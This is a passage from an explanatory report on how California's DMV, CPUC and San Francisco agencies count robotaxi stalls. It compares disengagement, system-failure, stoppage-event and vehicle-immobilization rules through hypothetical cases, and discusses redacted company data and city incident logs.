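It also listed categories, such as a fallback stop, a system that had deactivated itself, or an intervention by a remote employee. Reports would have been monthly. If a car had stopped, the company would have had to state how many minutes it took to clear the lane, and whether advice, a driver or a tow truck got it out. Companies would have had to report disengagements whether or not a simulation predicted a crash, presumably so that they couldn't leave out a takeover because the simulation showed no collision. The only exceptions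 were expected disengagements in a planned test or at the geographic edge of the operational design domain.

Case C would have been reportable under this draft because the car blocked an emergency vehicle, even with its automation on. Cases A and B are less certain because the draft didn't make clear whether a fallback stop or a remote intervention counted by itself or only served to classify one of the five occurrences. The DMV probably meant to include ordinary stalls, since the form would have had entries for a car that moved on a remote assistant's command and for one that company staff drove away.

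### Why the DMV abolished the count

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the industry was "collectively opposed" to the expansion. Companies argued that the draft would make them report similar events under three headings: disengagements, vehicle immobilizations and system failures. They said disengagements were the least connected to safety, because test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. They proposed replacing disengagements with system failures, a term the DMV had already defined in its draft rules for deployed cars. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied the revised draft of December 2025, adds that the companies wanted to avoid burdensome reporting on routine deactivations.

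The DMV agreed and removed disengagement reporting altogether. In its final explanation, it wrote that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is broader than the rule's wording. If the old rule had covered every takeover, the DMV's 2025 proposal would not have needed to add those that a driver merely considered appropriate. Companies may have reported more than they had to, but the complaint about routine takeovers fits the proposal better than the old rule.

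The complaint is reasonable for cars with test drivers, but it hardly applies to a driverless car that blocks a fire engine, because no test driver is there to use discretion. The DMV kept some of the proposal's questions about emergency vehicles, rail tracks and groups of cars, but moved them to the reports on vehicle immobilizations, its new category for driverless cars.

### The system-failure report

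For cars with test drivers, the replacement is a monthly report of what the DMV calls dynamic driving task performance relevant system failures. These are malfunctions, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the car, that prevent the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to one, whether the driver then keeps driving or brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

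Each entry gives the date, time, coordinates and cause. A company with nothing to report must tell the DMV so, and it reports its mileage separately. A company that applies to expand its driverless testing permit, for example to cover new areas or higher speeds, must also submit its failures from the previous year.

With this change, a driver who takes over from a working system no longer adds to the count, so caution is penalized much less. But the count also loses some useful warnings. If the company finds no malfunction, it can leave out a takeover that happened just before the software would have made a dangerous decision. The company still has to make a judgment, but now it judges whether something malfunctioned rather than whether safety required a takeover.

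The definition of a malfunction isn't entirely clear either. It includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and the possible causes include construction, weather and other road users. A company could therefore report a car's failure to handle a row of cones, or leave it out by arguing that the software had worked as designed.

Stalls can also be missing from the new report when a test driver is on board. If the system stops the car in a lane and the driver waits for remote advice, the driver hasn't taken over, so there is nothing to report. If the driver does take over, the entry doesn't have to include how long the car was stopped.

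None of the three cases involves a test driver, so none meets the testing rule. According to both the DMV's February announcement and the State Assembly paper, system-failure reporting also extends to deployment. A test driver's takeover can't trigger a report in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, though a takeover by the driver would be the equivalent in a deployed car that still needs one, such as a Mercedes-Benz.

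### When the old duty ended

The last annual reports covered December 1, 2024, to November 30, 2025, and the DMV published them on February 20, 2026. About 4.2 million of the 9 million test miles reported were driverless, according to the California State Assembly paper. On April 28, 2026, the DMV finalized the new rules without the disengagement section. Companies would have had to report on the months from December 2025 onward by January 1, 2027, but that requirement appears to have ended when the section was removed.

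The California DMV gave companies 120 days from the date the rules took effect to set up system-failure reporting. If that date was April 28, the duty to report began on August 26, 2026, and the first monthly reports were due in mid-September. That would leave a gap of almost nine months, from December 2025 to late August 2026, that neither the published disengagement reports nor the mandatory system-failure reports cover.

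## Stoppage events: the Public Utilities Commission's count

In January 2025, while the DMV was still collecting disengagement reports, the CPUC began to count stalls. Its "stoppage event" was the first reporting category in California that could include a robotaxi simply for being stuck. The data are less useful than one would expect from the definition, mainly because the largest company keeps some of its figures confidential.

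### The 2023 proposal

Under the CPUC's older rules, companies in its deployment programs reported each quarter how many collisions and citations they had, and how often they picked up or dropped off passengers more than 18 inches from the curb. They did not have to describe cases where a car got stuck without hitting anything. This omission mattered little while there were few driverless cars. Driverless passenger service averaged less than 10,000 miles per quarter before December 2022 and passed 138,000 in the next quarter, according to the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles Deployment and Pilot* (2024).

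In a May 25, 2023 ruling, Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma cited cars blocking traffic, light rail and first responders, and asked what new data the CPUC needed. She attached a plan from the agency's enforcement staff, the *CPED Staff Proposal* (2023), which would require companies to report every minimal risk condition by the 10th of the following month. For each one, they would give the time and place, whether the car blocked a travel, bike or transit lane, and whether police or other first responders were involved. They would also explain what caused the stop, what risk it created and what they had done to prevent another.

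The proposal had an entry for cars that started again without help, so it might have covered Case C, in which a car holds up a fire engine for four minutes and then resumes by itself. But the stop had to count as a minimal risk condition. Under the DMV's definition at the time, a car entered this condition when its automated system failed or a human driver did not respond to a request to take over. A company could have argued that neither had happened when a car paused in front of a fire engine.

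### What the companies and the city wanted

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox asked the CPUC to collect data only on cars that staff had to retrieve. They argued that the DMV required their cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, and that many such stops did not indicate a problem. Some of those cars are indeed parked safely at the curb, but the companies' proposal would have left out Case A, the 12-minute stall that ends with remote advice.

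The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), the companies' trade group, called data on minimal risk conditions irrelevant to safety. AVIA and Zoox later said the CPUC was straying from passenger safety into the work of the DMV and the federal government. AVIA and Waymo also worried that the public would misread totals that included routine stops. Cruise objected to the monthly deadline, saying it would have to hire people and take others away from improving the service.

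San Francisco's two transportation agencies thought the proposal was too narrow. The SFMTA runs the city's buses and streets, and the SFCTA plans and funds transportation. In their *Joint Post Workshop Comments* (2023), they warned that each company might define a minimal risk condition differently. They wanted companies to report every unplanned stop of at least 30 seconds that needed remote or in-person help, with a separate record for each car so that a cluster of stalls would be visible. Steven Shladover, a researcher who spoke at the CPUC's workshop, suggested counting every request for human help. The city's taxi workers wanted erratic driving reported too.

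The city agencies doubted that collecting the data was as difficult as the companies claimed. Since 2009, the SFMTA had used a camera system on its buses that saves video when a driver brakes or turns abruptly, and by 2023 the system was on 920 vehicles. The comparison is imperfect, because it is easier to detect hard braking with a sensor than to determine that a stationary car should be moving.

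They also had reason to distrust the figures the CPUC already collected. For the quarter ending in February 2023, Cruise reported no pickups or drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb, although the city still saw Cruise cars stop in travel lanes for passengers. Waymo redacted its figure.

San Francisco wanted the CPUC to settle the reporting rules before deciding whether Cruise and Waymo could expand. The CPUC approved both expansions in August 2023 but did not adopt the rules until November 7, 2024, in Decision 24-11-002.

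### What counts as a stoppage event

The decision sets three conditions for a stoppage event:

- A car operating under a CPUC permit has stopped.
- It "cannot proceed without outside assistance".
- The stop lasts at least 30 seconds to count in the company's monthly totals, or at least two minutes to need an individual report.

Outside assistance includes advice from a remote agent and help from company staff, first responders or anyone else at the scene. The monthly totals include every stop that someone has to attend in person, however short.

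Waiting at a red light, yielding to another road user and letting a passenger in or out don't count as stoppage events. If a routine stop turns into a stoppage event, the event's length includes the routine part. Suppose a car waits 40 seconds at a red light, fails to move when the light turns green, and drives on 90 seconds later with a remote agent's advice. The stoppage lasted 130 seconds, so the company has to report it individually.

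This is close to what San Francisco had asked for. The companies got the quarterly filing they wanted instead of monthly filing, and kept the existing procedure for claiming confidentiality. At Waymo's suggestion, the CPUC also changed the name from "immobilization", used in an earlier draft, to "stoppage event". It refused Waymo's request to count only stops with a passenger on board, because an empty car that stops may strand someone waiting to be picked up.

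A robotaxi that gets stuck at the curb counts as a stoppage event even if it isn't blocking anything, so a stoppage event isn't always a stall. Some stalls don't count, because the rule applies only to cars in passenger service, meaning those waiting for a booking, driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. A driverless car on a test run that no passenger could book appears to fall outside the rule, even if it blocks a street.

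The need for assistance is the hardest condition to apply. A car may be about to move when the agent's advice arrives, and the log may not show whether it would have gone anyway. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC in January that this can't always be determined without an expert reviewing each stop. It also warned that one of its totals might include waits at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. The decision excludes such routine waits, so Waymo's count is apparently broader than the definition. If another company filters its logs differently, the two companies' totals won't be comparable.

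### What goes into the reports

For each stoppage event of two minutes or more, the company identifies the car and gives its coordinates and the times when the stop began and ended. It also states whether the car was:

- more than 18 inches from the curb
- blocking a travel lane, a bike lane, a crosswalk or a curb ramp
- in the way of public transit
- blocking a fire station, an emergency vehicle with lights and sirens on, or an emergency scene
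- within 7.5 feet of a rail line

The decision's explanation adds blocked intersections to the list, but the formal order at the end leaves them out.

The company also reports whether somebody had to attend in person and whether the car was removed or drove on. If staff attended, it gives the times they were sent and arrived. The staff proposal included the time when a remote operator connected to the car, but the final list omits it, so a reader can't tell whether the operator took 11 minutes to connect or spent 11 minutes attending to the car.

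The required list also has no entry for the cause of a stoppage. The CPUC expects the data to help it monitor causes, but it dropped the written account in which companies would have explained them. Its staff could fix this fairly easily, because they can add fields to the form without another vote.

A company must also give the federal report number for any stoppage event connected with a collision it reported to NHTSA. In Case D, where another driver hits the stopped car, a researcher could use that number to learn how long the robotaxi had been stuck before the impact, which the federal form doesn't show.

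The fleet totals consist of the number of cars removed, the number that staff restarted on the spot, and the average time staff took to arrive and to clear the car. For all stoppages of 30 seconds or more, companies also give the average and median length and the percentage that ended in removal. The list doesn't include the total number of stoppages, but a reader can estimate it. If a company removed 40 cars in a month and those removals were 4% of its stoppages, it had about 1,000 stoppages.

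### Cases A, B and C

The table assumes each car is in passenger service under a CPUC deployment permit. For the first three months, the companies reported every stop of two minutes or more, whether or not the car had needed help, because they had asked for time to work out which stops needed assistance. They filed no fleet totals for those months.

| Case | January to March 2025 | Since April 2025 |
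|---|---|---|
| A: 12 minutes, ended by advice | Yes | Yes, if the car needed the advice |
| B: 40 minutes, ended by retrieval | Yes | Yes, with the times when staff left and arrived |
| C: fire engine held up for four minutes | Yes | No |

Case A shows the clearest improvement over the crash and disengagement rules, which did not count it. The company has to report how long the car was stopped and that it was blocking a lane.

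Case C does not count as a stoppage event because the car resumed by itself. The form has an entry for blocking an emergency vehicle, but a company reaches that entry only if the car needed help. Even under the simpler rule of early 2025, the company might have argued that the car was yielding to the fire engine. The incident could still reach the CPUC if somebody complained, since the decision also requires companies to report individual complaints, including those about blocked lanes.

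A company can therefore reduce its count without clearing the street any faster. The data leaves out a three-minute stop that the software resolves without an agent, but the fleet totals include a stop where the software contacts an agent after ten seconds and the car is moving again within a minute.

### Who reports, and when

All companies in the CPUC's deployment programs must report stoppage events. Companies in pilot programs must report them only for quarters in which they provide more than 300 passenger trips. An earlier draft set the limit at 300 miles, which even a very small service would soon have exceeded. In the spring of 2024, two of the four active pilot companies provided more than 300 trips.

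The first reporting period started on January 1, 2025, for deployment companies and on April 1 for pilot companies. Reports are due on May 1, August 1, November 1 and February 1, each covering the calendar quarter that ended a month earlier. A stall in early January can therefore go unreported until May. The CPUC can ask for data sooner, and did so after many Waymo cars stopped during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

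### What the public can see

The CPUC posts the reports on its website. According to its *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page, updated in August 2026, Waymo was the only company to file deployment reports for any quarter since stoppage reporting began. For April to June 2026, the page lists pilot reports from Nuro, Tensor, Waymo, WeRide and Zoox, but not from Tesla.

A company that considers some of its data confidential files a confidentiality claim and a public version with those cells marked "REDACTED". San Francisco had asked the CPUC to decide in advance which fields would be public. The city argued that information about a stall means little without the exact location, and that the license plates of a commercial fleet raise none of the privacy concerns that apply to a driver's own car. The CPUC put off the decision until it received complete claims for the new categories.

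The commission had still not ruled on the confidentiality claims in August 2026. The page lists Waymo's claims as "under review" for every deployment quarter back to the spring of 2022. The cells stay redacted during the review, so the public can't use the data, much as if the claims had been granted. Zoox has made claims for its pilot reports since the second quarter of 2025. When the CPUC (2024) announced the new rules, it promised that stoppage data would "inform public understanding" of how service interruptions affect safety.

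Zoox's public files contain enough data to calculate a rough stoppage rate. For April to June 2026, Platform Aeronaut, a website that imports the CPUC files and counts the rows in each, found 935 individual stoppage records for Zoox's driverless cars and 671 for its cars with a driver, or 1,606 in all. Zoox's cars drove 197,446 miles in passenger service that quarter, including miles without a passenger. That is 8.1 stoppages of two minutes or more per 1,000 miles, or one every 123 miles.

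The published mileage combines cars with and without a driver, so it gives only a minimum stoppage rate for the driverless ones. Zoox reported 36,451 trips in the quarter, according to Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting* (2026). If every trip had been driverless, there would have been 2.6 driverless stoppages per 100 trips. The rate would be higher if some of those trips had a driver.

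These rates count stoppage events, and some of the cars may have been at the curb. The row counts also don't show how long a typical stoppage lasted. The 671 stoppage records for cars with a driver are especially puzzling, because there are only 771 trip records. Perhaps these cars spent most of their time waiting for bookings, or perhaps Zoox counts help from its own driver as outside assistance, which the wording of the decision seems to allow. In February 2026, Zoox also revised two earlier quarters of driverless data because of errors in its passenger counts and, for one quarter, in its trip data.

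A rate for Waymo would matter much more, because Waymo reported at least 4.2 million trips in the same quarter, more than 100 times as many as Zoox. But Waymo claims confidentiality for its fleet-level stoppage data, so the public can't see how many cars it removed or how long its cars were usually stuck. Platform Aeronaut also marks Waymo's trip and mileage totals for 2026 as incomplete, because they are redacted in at least one filing.

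Waymo has made an exception for part of one day, during the December power cut. At a CPUC conference on January 9, 2026, it would not say how many cars had stopped, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 stoppage events, but said it was not giving up its claims over the quarterly data. The day was too unusual for this figure to represent a normal rate.

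### Proposals since 2025

The CPUC opened a new proceeding on robotaxis in August 2025. Waymo told the commission in January 2026 that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that needed a new rule. The SFMTA has asked the CPUC to make companies give local authorities the number, length and location of stoppage events on request, so that cities can judge the companies' emergency plans. The SFCTA's September 2025 proposal goes much further, with a five-stage permit system in which a company could expand only after meeting targets for unplanned stops and retrievals, among other things. This system would need stoppage data that companies couldn't withhold.

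CPUC staff have also raised the subject through individual permits. Before approving Waymo's filing in August 2026, they asked the company for more information on how it protects riders during "operational disruptions", according to the CPUC.

None of this had changed the definition by September 2026, when Commissioner Matthew Baker published a proposed decision on the first set of issues in the new proceeding. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) deals with exemptions, suspended permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built cars. The commissioners could vote on it from October 8, 2026, but as drafted it would leave the 2024 stoppage rules in place. The CPUC should now also receive reports of vehicle immobilizations, the DMV's narrower category of stall, because companies have to send it a copy of whatever they report to the DMV.

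## Vehicle immobilizations: the California DMV's count

The DMV counts a stall only if somebody has to fetch the car or drive it away. Under the rules that the California DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, a stop is a vehicle immobilization if it meets three conditions:

- A car "operating in a driverless configuration" has stopped in an active travel lane on a public road.
- The car can't continue the dynamic driving task.
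- Somebody must retrieve the car, or a person at the scene or a remote driver must drive it.

The definition sets no minimum duration for a stop. A one-minute stop counts if a field worker drives the car away, but an hour spent blocking a lane doesn't count if a remote assistant finds the car a way out. The CPUC's stoppage events would include that hour-long stop. They also include cars stuck at the curb, which the DMV leaves out because they aren't in a travel lane.

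### From "manual intervention" to a driver

In 2024, the state legislature tried to get more data on deployed robotaxis through AB 3061, which would have extended disengagement reports to them, but the bill did not become law. Another bill from that year, AB 1777, became law, but it mainly covers how companies respond to emergency officials and the police. The DMV took up the counting of stalls instead.

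The California DMV opened its first proposal for comment from April 25 to June 9, 2025. It then took comments on two revisions, the first in December 2025 and the second from January 21 to February 5, 2026. The January draft shows the old and new wording side by side. In the April version, a stop counted if the car couldn't continue and either had to be retrieved or required "manual intervention", a term the draft did not define.

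By January, the DMV had limited the category to driverless cars and replaced "manual intervention" with driving by a person at the scene or a remote driver. It adopted the January definition unchanged. The table shows how the outcome can depend on the wording.

| How a stop in a travel lane ends | April 2025 wording | Adopted wording |
|---|---|---|
| The software resolves it alone | No | No |
| The car follows a remote assistant's advice | Probably not | No |
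| Somebody at the scene clears an obstacle or restarts the system, and the car drives itself away | Arguable | Probably not |
| A remote driver drives the car | Arguable | Yes |
| Staff or a police officer drive the car | Yes | Yes |
| A tow truck removes the car | Yes | Yes |
| A test driver already in the seat takes over | Arguable | No |

In its final explanation, the California DMV calls the second change an expansion. It says the new wording covers both a person driving a car that has manual controls and a remote driver helping a car that has none. The new wording is broader if "manual" originally meant hands on a steering wheel, but narrower if it meant any help from a person.

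Suppose someone puts a traffic cone on a robotaxi's hood, and the car stays stopped until a company employee arrives 25 minutes later and lifts the cone off. The car then drives itself away. The CPUC counts this stop because somebody had to attend in person. The DMV probably doesn't, because nobody drove the car and lifting off a cone can hardly be called retrieving it.

The third row matters more than the second because the DMV does not seem to have treated remote advice as manual intervention. Its reporting form lists remote assistance among the efforts to move the car "before manual intervention".

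The restriction to driverless cars is easier to defend, because a test driver can usually move a stuck car within seconds, and the DMV's new system-failure reports cover the takeovers that follow a malfunction. But a test driver may instead wait in the lane for advice, and that stall appears in neither report.

### What happens to the five cases

Case B, the 40-minute stall that ends when staff drive the car away, is the only one of the three collision-free stalls that meets the definition of a vehicle immobilization.

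Case A does not count because the car moved on a remote assistant's advice after 12 minutes. This fits the DMV's reasoning about disengagements, where it wrote that disengagements, immobilizations and system failures all capture situations in which the automated system "ceases to perform the dynamic driving task". A system waiting for advice is still performing that task. The DMV counts the times a system stops performing it, so a car can block a lane without being counted.

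Case C does not count either, because the car resumed by itself after holding up the fire engine for four minutes. The form has an entry for blocking an emergency vehicle, but a company fills it in only if the stop already counts as an immobilization. If a firefighter had driven the car aside after two minutes, the company would probably have had to report both the stop and the blocked emergency vehicle, even though the delay was shorter.

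Cases D and E depend on what happens after the crash. In Case D, if another driver hits the stopped robotaxi and a tow truck has to remove it from the lane, the company reports an immobilization as well as a crash. It would report both even if the robotaxi had been waiting properly at a red light. In Case E, where two other vehicles collide, the company reports an immobilization only if the robotaxi itself needs to be retrieved or driven away.

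Whether a stall counts also depends on the type of remote help. Zoox's remote employees can only advise the car, so a stall that advice can't fix counts when somebody retrieves the car. If Tesla had a driverless permit in California, it would count as remote driving each time an operator took direct control to clear a lane. Waymo has a tool that makes a stopped car creep forward. A stall that ends this way is an immobilization only if using the tool counts as remote driving.

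The reported total can therefore be much smaller than the number of stalls. In an invented example, a fleet has 100 stalls in a month. Ten resemble Case C and last four minutes each, 80 resemble Case A and last 12 minutes each, and ten resemble Case B and last 40 minutes each. The company reports only the ten that resemble Case B, which total 400 minutes. Its cars blocked lanes for 1,400 minutes, so the report covers 10% of the stalls and 29% of the time. The real proportions could be quite different.

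A change in the total can also mislead. If the company hired more field workers and they reached some of the 12-minute stalls after eight minutes, the lanes would clear sooner but the number of immobilizations would rise. The number would fall if the company tried remote advice for longer before sending anyone, provided the advice eventually worked. A lower count is an improvement only if the cars don't spend more time waiting for advice, and the DMV's form can't show whether they do.

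### What companies report

For each immobilization, the company must give the following:

- the date and time
- the coordinates, to four decimal places
- the 17-character vehicle identification number
- the speed limit of the road, in meters per second
- how many minutes the car was stopped before a person at the scene or a remote driver drove it
- what had already been tried: the automated system, remote assistance or something else
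- how the car left the lane
- whether it was blocking an active emergency vehicle or a police or fire station
- whether it was interfering with the scene of an active emergency
- whether it had stopped on rail tracks
- whether several of the company's cars were immobilized at once and blocking a lane within 50 meters of each other

The numbering in the January draft suggests that the April version had only five of these entries: the time, the place, the car, the length of the stop and how the car left the lane. So the DMV asked for more detail about each immobilization while limiting which stops counted. Four of the six additions resemble items from its abandoned plan to expand disengagement reports. One of the four is broader than the earlier item, which mentioned only "heavy rail tracks". The new item refers to "rail tracks", which should also cover the light rail lines that run along some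 San Francisco streets.

The entry for groups of cars became narrower. The earlier plan covered several cars from one company obstructing traffic on the same road. Now the cars must all be immobilized and within 50 meters (about 164 feet) of each other. Two immobilized cars at opposite ends of a long block may not qualify, and two neighboring cars do not qualify if one of them recovers with remote advice.

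The DMV also changed how companies measure the length of a stop. In April, a stop lasted until the car had left the travel lane and the roadway. Now it ends when somebody drives the car. For Case B, the difference may be only a minute or two. If a car leaves on a tow truck, nobody drives it, so the new wording gives no obvious endpoint. A company could count the stop as over when the truck arrives or when it pulls away with the car. The data dictionary that comes with the DMV's reporting template would be a sensible place to settle this.

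The list of ways to leave the lane also includes a car "moved by command issued by the remote assistant", even though the definition excludes Case A, which ends that way. The option is probably left over from the deleted disengagement form, which has the same wording. "Driven by the autonomous test vehicle driver" is probably a leftover too, since a driverless car has no test driver. The remote assistant option could conceivably apply if the assistant finished a move that a person at the scene had started. But a company that selects it for an ordinary stall may be reporting something it didn't have to, and its total will look worse than that of a competitor that followed the definition.

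The form has no field for the cause, so a flat tire, a lost connection, a confusing row of cones and a crash that somebody else caused can all produce identical entries. The DMV does collect causes for system failures and could have used the same categories here. The form also leaves out some details that the CPUC collects, such as whether the car blocked public transit and when staff set out.

### When the reports are due, and who can see them

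A company with a driverless testing permit must file a report for each month, even one with no immobilizations, by the first business day on or after the 15th of the following month. This requirement began on the same day as system-failure reporting, probably August 26, 2026. The first report, due on September 15, would then have covered only the last six days of August, with the first full-month report due on October 15.

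The reporting timetable is less clear for fleets with deployment permits, which provide most paid robotaxi rides. The California DMV applies the same definition to deployed cars, and its April press release presents immobilizations as a new safety metric for the whole program. The department's explanation of the rules mentions data arriving "on a monthly or quarterly cadence". Since the test reports are monthly, deployed fleets probably report quarterly. If so, the first full quarter runs from October to December 2026, and companies will report on it in 2027.

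When a company first applies for a deployment permit, it must submit a summary of all its immobilizations from the previous 12 months, so a stall during testing can affect its chances of moving to paid service. A company applying to expand an existing deployment permit doesn't have to submit this summary, although the DMV can ask for more information.

The DMV also collects monthly mileage from test fleets, with separate figures for driverless cars. Anyone with both files could calculate immobilizations per mile, which isn't possible with the federal crash data.

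The immobilization data may be hard to get, because the rule does not require the DMV to publish anything. Companies that submit data must provide a version with confidential business information removed, and must justify each redaction. The DMV may have to release that version to someone who requests it under the California Public Records Act. The Act's exemptions include trade secrets, and Waymo has already claimed confidentiality for similar figures at the CPUC. No totals from the first months of reporting seem to have been published.

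### The argument over the narrow definition

The companies' objections to duplicate and routine reports were mainly about disengagements. On immobilizations, they wanted to know what "manual intervention" meant. The DMV agreed that the term needed explaining and changed the text.

A narrow definition has practical advantages. A company knows when it has sent someone to fetch a car, and a bystander, a tow company or the police can often confirm it. It is much harder to establish whether a car needed the advice it received, as Waymo told the CPUC. Two companies that count retrievals are therefore more likely to count the same thing. The DMV was also trying to reduce manual work. It dropped a requirement for permit applicants to explain the cause of each hard-braking event because doing so takes a lot of labor. A company can fill in most of the immobilization form from its logs.

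The broader count that San Francisco's transportation agencies requested from the CPUC in 2023 would include stops that end with remote advice. A city has good reason to prefer this count, because the vehicles behind a robotaxi are stuck for just as long whether an employee advises it or drives it. Cases A and B would both count, and they would differ only by the 28 additional minutes. Even this count would miss Case C, because the car needed no help.

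The DMV can investigate incidents to fill gaps in its regular data. Under the 2026 rules, it can send a company a preliminary information notice after a credible report from a public agency or a member of the public, or after a post on a public website. It can then ask the company to identify all incidents of the same type, explain their causes and hand over video. A company that does not respond risks losing its permit. An investigation could produce a far better account of Case C than a row in a spreadsheet, but the DMV has to hear about the incident first. The new reports were supposed partly to free the department from depending on news and social media, but it still depends on them for stalls that end with advice.

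Retrievals alone would be a reasonable measure of how often the technology fails completely. To measure obstruction, the DMV would also need the number and length of the stops that remote assistants resolve. The DMV already has a form with an option for these stops, so the change would not be technically difficult.

### Hard braking, police notices and operating limits

The 2026 rules introduced three other tools that can cover incidents outside the immobilization reports.

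The first is a monthly report of hard braking, which only companies with testing permits have to file. An event counts if the automated system brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and the car slows by at least 3 meters per second, or 6.7 mph. Braking at that rate for half a second slows the car by only 2.5 meters per second, so a reportable event has to be slightly longer or harder.

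For each event, the company reports what the system identified as the reason for braking. One option is "no recognized object", which could reveal the kind of needless braking that NHTSA investigated at Cruise. However, the rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, so it doesn't cover a robotaxi that brakes sharply on a 25 mph city street. It also doesn't cover one that rolls gently to a stop and stays there.

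The second tool is the notice of noncompliance, which police officers have been able to issue since July 1, 2026, under a rule the DMV adopted in April. The officer must have seen the alleged violation and must confirm that the autonomous technology was engaged. An officer who thinks the car's behavior was dangerous can mark the notice for priority review, which gives the company 24 hours instead of 72 to send it to the DMV.

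In its press release, the department describes the notices as covering moving violations, but the regulation covers any alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance. A stall could therefore lead to a notice if stopping there was illegal. This is the most direct way for Case C to reach the DMV's files, provided a police officer saw it. The fire crew's account would not be enough for a notice, though the fire department could itself report the incident to the DMV.

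The DMV's third tool is to restrict a company's operations. It can reduce the company's fleet, limit its area, road types or hours, ban driving in certain weather, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. It can do so immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could be finished. The company can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data showing it has fixed the problem.

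The DMV used this power against Waymo on November 11, 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes the two incidents behind the decision. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective work after similar problems in May.

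Waymo could continue driverless service on surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The DMV did not have the option of a partial restriction like this when it dealt with Cruise in 2023.

The freeway incidents also show how much the regular reports can miss. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and counting stalls would not have revealed the problem either, because the cars kept driving when they should have stopped or turned away.

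No particular number of immobilizations triggers a restriction. A robotaxi stopped on rail tracks or in front of a fire station might meet the test for an imminent hazard, but a fleet that repeatedly delays buses probably would not. The ordinary grounds for restricting a testing permit are mostly rule violations and unreasonable risks of accident or injury. The DMV could still treat repeated stalls as such a risk, but it would have to rely on reports that leave out the stalls resolved by remote advice.

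## What cities counted for themselves

San Francisco began collecting reports of stalled robotaxis in the spring of 2022, more than two years before the CPUC did. The city couldn't make companies report anything, so it depended on people who saw a stalled car or got stuck behind one. Austin's public log, which goes back to 2023, works in much the same way. Both records include stalls that the crash and disengagement rules missed, but neither can show how often robotaxis stall.

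### How San Francisco built its record

In late May 2022, managers at San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management noticed that people were calling 911 about driverless cars blocking travel lanes. The SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), a letter opposing Cruise's expansion, describes reports of some cars stuck for a few traffic-light cycles and others for hours. One driver had gone onto the sidewalk to get past.

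The city called these events unplanned stops. Its definition covered cars that reached a minimal risk condition in a travel lane and cars that staff had to retrieve. It left out cars at the curb or on private property.

Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, the city received reports of 92 separate unplanned stops, most of them by Cruise cars. The SFMTA compared their locations with its street maps:

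- 88% were on streets with bus, light rail or streetcar service.
- 70% were on the High Injury Network, the 12% of the city's streets that account for more than 68% of severe and fatal crashes.
- 60% were on the bike network.
- 19% were in intersections.

Transit staff kept their own logs of what delayed buses and trains, and in October 2022 the SFMTA instructed them to standardize the entries. The protest letter gives no total for these logs, but it estimates, for three incidents that September, how long the transit vehicle waited and how many riders were on board. A 911 call would rarely include those details.

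The city's database also drew on 311, its non-emergency line, and on tagged social media posts, according to the SFCTA. Its October 2023 presentation, *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs*, also lists news and city staff reports as sources. The presentation sorts the incidents into erratic driving and unplanned stops, but gives no separate start date or total for social media.

From about April 2022, the fire department told firefighters to file a report whenever a driverless car changed what they would normally have done, or whenever they thought its behavior was dangerous. Darius Luttropp, the deputy chief in charge of operations, described this in a sworn declaration accompanying *San Francisco’s Motion to Stay Resolution Approving Authorization* (SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning Department, 2023), which asked the CPUC to suspend Cruise's new permission. Firefighters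 used a general "Unusual Occurrence" form until June 5, 2023, when the department gave them a special form because so many reports were about driverless cars.

Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, counted 55 fire department reports as of August 8, 2023, the vast majority written since May. Luttropp put the total at nearly 60 by August 11. The reports cover stalled cars as well as cars that drove over hoses or failed to yield. Of the 15 reports Mission Local describes, nine are mainly about a car that had stopped in the way. The site picked the most striking ones, so the proportion among all the reports may be different.

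By August 16, 2023, the city had more than 600 reports from all its sources.

| Source | Start | What led to an entry | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the city, initially through 911 | Late May 2022 | Somebody reported a driverless car blocking a lane | 92 unplanned stops, May 29 to December 31, 2022 |
| Transit staff logs | Standardized from October 2022 | A delay to a bus or train | No separate total |
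| 311 and social media | Not stated | A complaint or a tagged post | No separate total |
| Fire department reports | About April 2022 | A car changed what a crew did, or seemed dangerous | 55 by August 8, 2023; nearly 60 by August 11 |
| All sources together | Launch of driverless operation | Any interference with the street | More than 600 by August 16, 2023 |

The table's figures of 92 and 600 aren't comparable counts of stalls, because the larger one covers a longer period and includes erratic driving. The October 2023 presentation charts incidents by month up to August and fire department incidents up to September 27, but the city doesn't seem to have published a later total.

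### Missing stalls and double counting

The record misses some stalls. Cruise's paid service ran only at night in 2022, when few people were out to notice a stuck car, and the SFMTA assumed it knew of only some of the incidents. Luttropp thought the fire department's count was also too low, because firefighters often have to go straight from one emergency to the next.

Uneven reporting affects the locations too. Seventy percent of the stops were on 12% of the streets, but busy streets probably carry more robotaxis and certainly have more people who might call 911. A stall on a quiet residential street at 3 a.m. could easily go unreported. The city has good reason to worry about the many stalls on important streets, but the percentages don't show that a robotaxi is more likely to stall there per mile.

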